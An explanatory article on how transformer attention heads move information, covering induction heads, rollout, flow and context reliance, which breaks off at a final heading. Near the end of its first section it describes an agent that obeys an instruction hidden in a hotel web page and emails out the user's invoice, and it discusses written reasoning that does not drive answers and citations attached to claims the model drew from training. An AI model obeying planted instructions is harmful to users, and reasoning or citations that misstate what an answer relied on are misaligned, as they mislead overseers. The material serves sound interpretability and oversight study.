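# What attention heads retrieve, and which context a transformer relies on

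## How attention moves information in a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, its context, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all today's models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits the text into small units and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Attention is the operation that moves information from one vector to another, and the components that perform it are called attention heads.

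Attention heads are a central subject of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break neural networks into parts that a person can understand. Part of the interest is practical, because people usually can't tell from a model's answer whether it depends on a document in the context, a stray remark three pages earlier, or nothing in the context at all.

### From a sentence to a set of vectors

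A competent model continues the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". If each of the other words takes one, the sentence has ten tokens. Each token has a position, which is its numbered place in the sequence.

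The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned in training. At this stage, the vector at the last position represents only the token "of". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model that made its prediction directly from these vectors could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". It might well predict "the" after "of", but it would have no basis for predicting "Rome".

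A real model sends the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP part. Each part computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at a position is therefore a running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added since, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

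After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token, so the model also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "is". Only the prediction at the end of the text is used to write new text. To write a second token, the model appends the first one to the text and runs again.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network that works within a single position. At "city", it takes the vector and adds its output to that same vector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example of how attention and MLP layers work together. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next MLP layer responds to the mixture of the two by raising the probability of "Prize". The neuron could not do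 this alone, because "Nobel" is at a different position.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the MLP handles each position independently, the heads read the current position and all earlier ones, and the residual stream is the only channel between components. So any information from "Colosseum" that helps make "Rome" likely after "of" must have reached "of" through attention heads, in one step or several.

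A causal mask built into the architecture lets attention heads at each position read only from that position and earlier ones. So the vectors at "Colosseum" are identical at every layer whether the sentence continues with "the city of" or "the country of".

### One head by hand

A head at a given position computes three kinds of short vector, often with 64 or 128 entries. The query comes from the current position. A key comes from each position that the head may read, and so does a value. The head compares its query with each key by taking their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides by the square root of the key's length:

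score = (query · key) / √d

The result is the attention score, which measures how well one query matches one key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which sum to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a head at the position of "of" can read only three positions, and its scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. Another matrix maps the value at each position to the size of the residual stream. In the table, each transformed value has only two entries. All the numbers are invented.

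| Position read | Score | e to the score | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| "city" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| "of" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.76, 0.33) |

Finally, the head adds the weighted sum, (0.76, 0.33), to the residual stream at "of". When researchers write that a head "attends to" or "looks at" a word, they mean this weighted sum.

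Because the weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to place its full weight somewhere. Dividing by √d matters because vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and larger scores make the softmax more lopsided. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 would have given weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

A position with a small weight can also make a large contribution. If the transformed value at "of" were (10, 10), that position would add 0.9 to each entry with a weight of only 0.09, more than "Colosseum" adds to any entry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to judging influence by attention weights alone, since the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

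An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes from there. Elhage and colleagues treat the two pairs as separable units, called the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit.

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own result. One of the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had a single layer with 12 heads. With 12 heads per layer, a model as deep as GPT-3 would have 1,152 heads. Real models have hundreds or thousands.

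Heads in later layers also read vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) illustrate this with the word "bank" in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The word's starting vector doesn't specify which kind of bank is meant, and heads that read "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text add the information that it is a riverbank. A head in a later layer that reads the position of "bank" then also picks up some of the information from "water" and "mud". Similarly, a late head that puts all its weight on "city" in the Colosseum sentence may be carrying information about the Colosseum.

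### Ablation, patching and features

Researchers find out what a component does mainly by interfering with it. Ablation means removing or masking part of the model or its input and measuring how the output changes. To ablate a head, researchers overwrite its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a model. Researchers can also ablate text by deleting a token, running the model again, and comparing the probability of the answer before and after. Both kinds of ablation can push the model into a state that ordinary text would never produce, and the output may then change for that reason alone.

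Patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate this with the Colosseum sentence and a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. They took the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A proper study goes beyond a single demonstration and repeats the swap across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

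Patching is more precise than ablation because the experimenter chooses the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patch from "The Louvre is in" tests which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence tests which parts deal with the language. Zeroing the same component would disturb the processing of both.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents some recognisable property. The further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a very long list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built lists of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer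 than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge.

The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's vectors, so they may have missed as much as 35%. Researchers still dispute whether such lists capture the directions the model uses.

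### Where a head read, what it carried, and what the answer relied on

The head in the table put 0.67 of its weight on "Colosseum". Such weights show where a head read, and anyone with access to the model's internals can print them easily. Establishing what the head carried is harder, because the vector at "Colosseum" may hold the landmark, its location, the language of the sentence and much else, and the head passes on only part of this.

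Removing the head might have changed the answer little, even if the head carried the right information, because other heads supplied it too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally contribute little but start doing a job when ablation disables the head that usually does it. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

Context reliance is how much removing a piece of context would change the output. Researchers can calculate it by comparing the model's probabilities with and without that piece, but they can't infer it from facts about single heads. Ablating each head in turn might barely affect the answer, even when removing the word "Colosseum" would change it greatly. And if the context includes a travel guide with the sentence "The Colosseum is in Rome", heads may well attend to that sentence and carry "Rome" forward, yet the model would still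 give the same answer without it because it learned the fact in training.

Context reliance is the property that matters for safety, because people who supervise a model need to know which context an output depends on before they decide whether to trust or block it. Attention weights give only indirect evidence of this.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether models that answer questions from retrieved passages, and cite them, rely on those passages. It replaced a value in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and repeated the question. A model that relies on the passages gives the false value, while one that relies on its training repeats the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from training. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims that came from training,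 about as often as to the rest, so readers could not use a citation to tell whether a claim came from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one and on the model's instructions. For one of the models, the share was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. In an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model instructed to answer only from the context declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic passages, even when it could demonstrably have answered without them.

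Written reasoning is a second case. Many models write out steps before they answer, and overseers would like to catch errors and bad intentions by reading them. But as Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, an answer can draw directly on the prompt and bypass the steps. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the steps were needed, so one has to change them and check whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct chain of reasoning, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of runs on school mathematics and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The written steps therefore hardly constrained the answer on the easier problems.

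Removing a step is a weaker test than corrupting one, because the remaining steps may imply the missing one. This may partly explain why, in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions.

The third case is an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. A user asks it to compare hotels. One hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address, and the agent sends an email. Heavy attention to the hidden instruction would be weak evidence that it caused the email, since a model has to process an instruction whether it obeys or refuses it. The operator needs to know whether the agent would have sent the email without the hidden instruction. If so, the user's own request probably explains the email; if not,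 the agent was following someone other than the user.

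## What theory says about where a head reads and what it copies

Once training has fixed a head's matrices, some facts about what the head can read and copy follow from algebra alone and hold for every possible text. Elhage and colleagues worked these out in December 2021, mostly for small models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. The algebra explains how an answer can depend on a word that the head supplying the answer barely reads, but an operator can't use it to determine whether an agent would have sent an email without the hidden instruction.

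### One matrix for reading, one for writing

Call the residual-stream vector at the current position x_q, and the vector at a position that the head may read x_k. The head multiplies x_q by its query matrix W_Q to get the query, and x_k by its key matrix W_K to get the key. The dot product of the two is

(W_Q x_q)ᵀ (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and W_QK is short for the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Dividing by √d gives the attention score. Mathematicians call an expression of this kind a bilinear form, because doubling either vector doubles the result. The entry in row i and column j of W_QK gives the amount that entry i of the current vector and entry j of the earlier one add to the score when both equal 1.

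Where a head reads depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_QK. If someone doubled W_Q and halved W_K, every query and key would change, but W_QK would stay the same and the head would read from the same places. Many models also add constant vectors, called biases, to queries and keys. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, fold these into a single matrix by appending a 1 to every residual-stream vector.

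The writing side simplifies in the same way. The head multiplies each x_k by its value matrix W_V, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O. Because these steps are linear, their order doesn't matter:

output at q = sum over k of (weight of k) × W_OV x_k, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK affects the output only through the attention weights, and W_OV only through the vectors those weights multiply, so researchers can study the query-key and output-value circuits separately. The current position affects how much weight an earlier position gets, but not the vector that is multiplied by that weight. If "city" and "of" each put a weight of 0.3 on "Colosseum", then "Colosseum" contributes the same vector to the head's output at both positions.

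Elhage and colleagues make the separation precise with a thought experiment in which one runs the model on a text, records every attention weight, then runs it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the next-token scores before the final softmax are then a linear function of the input tokens, so each score can be split exactly into contributions from each token along each route through the heads.

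The heads in a layer don't interact either. Textbooks usually describe a layer as concatenating the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one output matrix. This is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. Ablating one head therefore leaves the outputs of the other heads in that layer unchanged, so any compensation has to come from later layers.

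### How much one head can carry

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers often study, residual-stream vectors have 768 entries, while queries, keys and values have 64. W_QK is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two matrices with 49,152 entries each. Its rank is at most 64 because the two matrices share a dimension of 64, so there are at least 704 independent directions in which x_k can change without affecting the score.

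The same limit applies to W_OV. Even a head that puts all its weight on one position copies at most a 64-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional vector, and an attention map doesn't show which part. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (2023) proves that a single attention unit can average q chosen items only if the dimension of its vectors is at least roughly proportional to q.

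A head may use far fewer than 64 directions at a time. Franco and Crovella split the W_QK of each head in GPT-2 small into 64 matrices, each pairing one direction in the current vector with one direction in the earlier vector. The score is the sum of 64 terms, one from each matrix. They ran the model on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and discarded the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only 2 or 3. The result covers one small model on one kind of sentence, and the discarding rule itself tends to leave few terms.

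### What one layer can do

In a model with a single attention layer, the head reads the tokens' starting vectors, which come straight from a lookup table. Multiplying the head's matrices by that table, and by the matrix that turns final vectors into predictions, therefore gives two tables whose rows and columns are tokens. The first holds the attention score when token B reads token A, and the second holds how much reading A raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token C. Together they describe patterns of the form "A ... B, then C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. One they found is "Israel ... K, then nes", which forms the start of "Knesset".

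With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read through. Many of the largest entries describe copying, in which reading a token raises the probability of that same token. In the one-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying heads, according to a summary statistic they consider useful but imperfect.

Separating reading from writing also leads to a characteristic mistake. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". It has to read "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it writes has to favour both "mind" and "bay". That output can't depend on whether the head is reading from "in" or "at", so the head also raises the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their trained models.

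The two tables still don't fully describe a one-layer model, because positions compete for weight. Suppose "keep" has a score of 4 when read from "in", and the only other position has a score of 0. Then "keep" gets a weight of 0.98. If the text also contains a token with a score of 8 whose transformed value is zero, the weight on "keep" falls to 0.02. This third token suppresses the skip-trigram without adding anything to the head's output. Two heads with this kind of suppression can detect whether exactly one of two conditions holds, which no sum of independent skip-trigrams can do.

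Each head has only one set of attention weights at each position, so adding heads isn't equivalent to widening one. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a proof that two narrow heads can solve tasks that a single head of any width can't.

### Three kinds of composition

A second attention layer reads vectors to which the first layer has already added something. Write u_q and u_k for what the first layer added at the two positions. The score in a second-layer head is then, before the division by √d,

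(x_q + u_q)ᵀ W_QK (x_k + u_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k + u_qᵀ W_QK x_k + x_qᵀ W_QK u_k + u_qᵀ W_QK u_k

The first term compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. In the second term, an earlier head helps build the query, and in the third, an earlier head helps build the key. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition and K-composition. The last term involves both. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this division to choose which pathways to ablate in a small two-layer model.

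In V-composition, a later head's value matrix also picks up content that an earlier head wrote to the position being read. The two heads act like one head that reads wherever the earlier one read, and whose writing matrix is the later head's W_OV times the earlier head's W_OV. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each read the previous token combine into a virtual head that fetches content from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a combined head like this because they work through the later head's softmax.

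GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, so it has 9,504 virtual heads, each made up of a head and another in a later layer. These pairs may not matter much. When Elhage and colleagues froze the attention weights of their two-layer model and blocked every route that passed through two heads in succession, its predictions got only slightly worse. They suspected that virtual heads have a larger effect in large models.

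### An induction head finds a surname

K-composition makes the induction head work. An example with invented names is "Dr Quill met Captain Brask. Dr", which most readers would continue with "Quill". We assume that each word is one token, that the full stop is its own token, and that both instances of "Dr" are the same token.

A one-layer model has trouble telling which surname followed "Dr". If it has learned that surnames tend to follow "Dr", a head at the second "Dr" could read both surnames and copy them. But the keys at "Quill" and "Brask" each depend only on the token and its position, so neither contains any information about which title came before.

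With two layers, the model can solve the problem in three steps.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer reads, at every position, the token just before it, and writes a transformed copy of that token into the residual stream. The vector at "Quill" now carries a mark that amounts to "preceded by Dr", and the vector at "Brask" one that amounts to "preceded by Captain".
2. At the second "Dr", the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the token "Dr". Its W_QK gives a high score to any position whose mark was made from the same token.
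3. The head puts nearly all its weight on "Quill". Its W_OV turns the surname's vector into one that raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

The table gives invented scores for the induction head at the second "Dr".

| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Quill | preceded by "Dr" | 6 | 0.985 |
| 3 | met | preceded by "Quill" | 0 | 0.002 |
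| 4 | Captain | preceded by "met" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | Brask | preceded by "Captain" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | . | preceded by "Brask" | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7 | Dr | preceded by "." | 0 | 0.002 |

In symbols, if x stands for the starting vector of "Dr", the term that produces the 6 is

xᵀ W_QK W_OV x

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. The same vector stands at both ends. The two matrices in the middle come from different heads in different layers, and training has to fit them together so that their product is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ. Nothing in the expression depends on what the token means or on what usually follows it, so the mechanism also works for names that never occurred in training.

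The induction head finds "Quill" by a mark that another head wrote there. Changing the first "Dr" to "Prof" leaves the starting vector of "Quill" the same, but the mark becomes "preceded by Prof". The score then drops from 6 to 0, and the head no longer singles out the surname. So the prediction depends heavily on the first "Dr", even though the induction head gave it a weight of only 0.002. Someone who looked only at that head's attention weights would conclude that the first "Dr" was irrelevant.

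*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a real instance in GPT-2 small, using the sentence about Mary and John. One head (number 11 in layer 4) moves information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". Another head (number 5 in layer 5) then attends from the second "John" back to "went". Anyone who didn't know about the first step would see the second as a pointless link between a name and a verb.

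If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied put their weight on the first position and contribute nothing. Adding a second mark for the token two places back would let a head match a longer phrase, so it could retrieve one surname after "Dr Ana" and another after "Captain Ana". Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model relied on just one previous-token head. After later fixing a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams, they found that two of the induction heads also used a head that reads the last several tokens.

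### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on what a single layer can do. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. (*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls any transformer that does this an induction head, whereas Elhage and colleagues use the name for the head in the later layer.)

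In the proof, two people use the model to communicate. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They write a text in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. All of Bob's symbols are 0 except for a "?" just before the bit he wants, and the text ends with another "?". At the end, a model that solves the task has to output the bit Bob wants.

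In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own bits and their places. For each head, she can therefore summarize her half of the text as one weighted average of value vectors and one number for its total share of the softmax. Bob combines this with his half to get the answer. Alice's message is roughly h × m × p bits long, where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of their vectors and p the number of bits of precision. Since Bob might need any of the k bits, the message must be at least k bits long, so h × m × p has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

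This result describes how h × m × p must grow with input length, and it doesn't rule out induction in a one-layer model of ordinary size. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads with 64 entries each. At 16 bits per entry, h × m × p is 12,288, well above the 2,048 tokens that those models could read. The theory therefore leaves open whether such a model learns induction in practice, a question that training experiments partly answer. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism, but single-layer models did not.

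### Which path a trained model takes

The rewriting of attention is exact when the attention weights are frozen, but freezing them leaves out why they took those values, which is often the interesting part. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to. They regard the formation of attention patterns as the core remaining problem. Because of the softmax, changing any token can alter the weight on every other token, even those whose scores stay the same.

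Normalisation complicates the scores further. Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose other components add unrelated material at "Quill" that doubles the length of the vector there but doesn't alter the mark. Rescaling then roughly halves the mark, so the score falls from 6 to 3 and the weight on "Quill" from 0.985 to 0.77. Elhage and colleagues can fold all of normalisation into the neighbouring matrices except this scaling factor, which varies with the text.

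Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The dot product then becomes x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_k, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. The head therefore has a different W_QK for each distance, so two vectors that match well at a distance of 5 tokens may match poorly at 500.

Some newer designs tie the reading and writing matrices together. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one shared compressed vector, so training can't adjust the two circuits entirely independently. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12, and the paper hypothesizes that the shared vector explains this.

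MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, are the largest omission. They apply a nonlinear function, so one can't multiply through them as one can through attention with frozen weights. If an MLP layer between the two heads alters the mark at "Quill", the product W_QK W_OV no longer describes the whole match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers.

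Even in a model where the algebra is exact, several mechanisms can produce the same prediction. If position information is in the residual stream, an early head at the second "Dr" can find the first "Dr" and copy its position number, 1. A later head then queries for position 2 and copies "Quill". This mechanism uses Q-composition and needs no mark at the surname. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a third mechanism in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text. A blank contains no token to build a query from, so earlier heads write information about neighbouring tokens at both the blank and the position to copy from. A later head then matches the two.

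Several heads can also share one job. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences governed by several independent hidden factors, for which the correct calculation was known. The task fixed only the sum of the heads' contributions, so the heads could divide the work in different ways. Depending on the data, the number of heads and the course of training, a head could specialise in one factor, share a factor with other heads, or handle several factors at once.

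Jermyn and colleagues found signs of the same thing in an 18-layer language model. They trained a simpler substitute to imitate one layer and represent what it moved as a set of features. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found that where information moves and what moves are probably coupled in trained models, even though the two circuits are separate in the algebra. They present these results as preliminary. If the results hold up, a list of what each head does alone would miss part of what the heads do together. It takes experiments on a trained model to find out which paths it uses and whether it contains induction heads.

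## What theory says about repeated mixing

After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of information from its own token and others. The position of "Quill", for example, also holds information from "Dr". An attention weight of 0.9 on a position is therefore not a weight of 0.9 on the word there. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, one head attends to the word "a" because of what an earlier head wrote at that position.

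Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) measured the mixing in BERT, a 12-layer Google model whose heads read in both directions. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each token's starting vector, and expressed each response as a share of the total. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had the largest share.

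These shares measure sensitivity, and a word with a small share can still be easy to recognise. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn BERT's final vectors back into starting vectors. For 93% of tokens, the result was closer to the right token than to any other in the same text.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace weights on mixed vectors back to the original tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. It multiplies the weights along every route through the layers and adds up the routes. Let W_l be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads, and let I be the identity matrix, in which every position gives 1 to itself and 0 to the rest. Then

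A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

rollout after L layers = A_L × A_(L−1) × ... × A_1

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries the existing vector past the layer unchanged.

A small example has three tokens and two layers with one head each. In layer 1, position 2 places 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In layer 2, position 3 places 0.9 of its attention on position 2 and 0.1 on itself. The table shows how much of the final vector at position 3 each method attributes to each token.

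| Token | Layer 2 weight alone | Product of the weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 | 0.55 |

Layer 2 never attends to position 1, yet token 1 is the main source under the plain product and the smallest source under rollout. The two methods use the same attention weights and differ only in what they assume about the residual connection. The plain product assumes that each layer replaces the vector at a position, while rollout assumes that half of the old vector remains. If a share r remains, token 1's weight is (1 − r)² × 0.72, which is 0.58 when r is 0.1 and 0.007 when r is 0.9.

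The right value of r depends on the length of the vector a head writes relative to the vector already there, so it can't be determined from attention weights. It varies by head, position and text. Abnar and Zuidema get one half by giving equal weight to the existing vector and the attention-weighted average of the vectors. This leaves out the MLP layers and the value and output matrices, which may shrink what a head reads to almost nothing.

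The second method, attention flow, treats the same averaged weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from the final vector back to each token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets 0.40, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.40. Flow is an upper estimate for each token separately, and the estimates needn't add up to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow with a direct measure of context reliance. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the verb after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Token rankings from last-layer attention weights had an average correlation of 0.29 with the rankings from this test, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.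 First-layer attention weights, which are computed while each position still holds only its own token, reached 0.69.

The advantage nearly vanished on a pretrained model, a small relative of BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the last-layer scores with the gradients of the output, the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that they didn't test either method against relevance judgements made independently of the model, and compared them only with raw attention. Flow is also slow, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length. Doubling the length multiplies the time by 16.

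Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask. They warn that in a model with one, both methods favour early tokens because more positions can read them, and that users should correct for the number of positions each token can reach. Without this correction, rollout applied to a chatbot will tend to rank the start of the prompt as most important.

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) describes a related limit on the model itself. A position can control how much it reads directly from a source, but it can't separately control how much of that source arrives through the positions in between. A head that reads "Quill" could use its W_OV to discard the mark from "Dr", but it would then discard such marks at every position it reads.

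### Pure attention makes all positions alike

Each attention head averages vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging tends to make the vectors equal. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved how quickly this happens in a network of attention layers without MLP layers or residual (skip) connections. The vectors at all positions converge to the same vector, so the matrix with these vectors as its rows approaches rank one.

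Write R_L for the distance between the matrix after L layers and the nearest matrix with identical rows. With H heads per layer and queries of length d, the theorem gives

R_L ≤ (4βH / √d)^((3^L − 1)/2) × R_0^(3^L)

where β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weight matrices. For a single layer, this amounts to cubing the distance and multiplying it by 4βH/√d. If that factor is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially with depth.

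Averaging alone would make the vectors converge more slowly. The cubing happens because similar vectors produce similar queries, so the positions begin to attend to the same places in the same proportions, which makes their vectors more similar still. The theorem guarantees collapse when 4βH is below √d and the starting vectors are close enough. Dong and colleagues call this condition pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside it.

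Real transformers have residual connections, which remove the guarantee. Dong and colleagues show that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the distance never shrinks, however deep the network. In the simplest, the value matrices are zero and the input passes through unchanged. They prove only that a model with residual connections can avoid collapse, not how far from it a trained model must stay. MLP layers can slow the collapse by amplifying small differences between positions, but normalisation doesn't prevent it.

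They also removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, Albert and XLNet, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed quickly. The MLP layers didn't seem to help, but without the residual connections these layers received vectors unlike any from training, so the experiment is weak evidence about what they do in an intact model.

In working models, residual connections let information skip most layers and pass through only one or two heads. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial tasks, then made predictions using routes of only one length at a time. Routes through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer routes did little better than guessing. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they blocked two-head routes in their two-layer model. Even when information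 passes through only one head, earlier heads can still influence that head's attention weights, as in induction.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head reads three positions whose transformed values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 1, and weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 do too, so the output alone is not enough to identify which weights the head used.

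Brunner and colleagues proved that in long texts, different attention weights can normally produce the same output. A head's output at one position is a weighted sum of n value vectors, each with d entries. Matching that output imposes d conditions on the n weights, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 adds another. When n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. Small enough changes keep all the weights positive. With 64 entries per vector and 512 tokens, there are at least 447 such directions.

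This result applies fully to models with residual connections and MLP layers, because everything after the head receives only the head's output. Prompts often have thousands of tokens, so the length condition is also easy to meet.

This result is narrower in practice than it may sound. The model still computes one definite set of weights. The proof also holds the value vectors fixed and doesn't address whether the head's queries and keys could produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) examines that question and finds that the number of dimensions in the key vectors also matters. When keys have few dimensions, a head can produce only a limited range of score patterns, which rules out many of the alternatives.

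Large attention weights can mislead, because some of the weight a head assigns may have no effect on its output. Brunner and colleagues subtract this part and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the tokens that separate sentences, but effective attention does not, so the peak did not affect those heads' output. The two measures did not differ for texts of up to 64 tokens, as the theorem predicts, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer.

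Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a different correction that keeps them positive and summing to 1. Neither correction undoes the mixing from earlier layers, so both still describe positions rather than words.

### Distinct texts, nearly the same final vector

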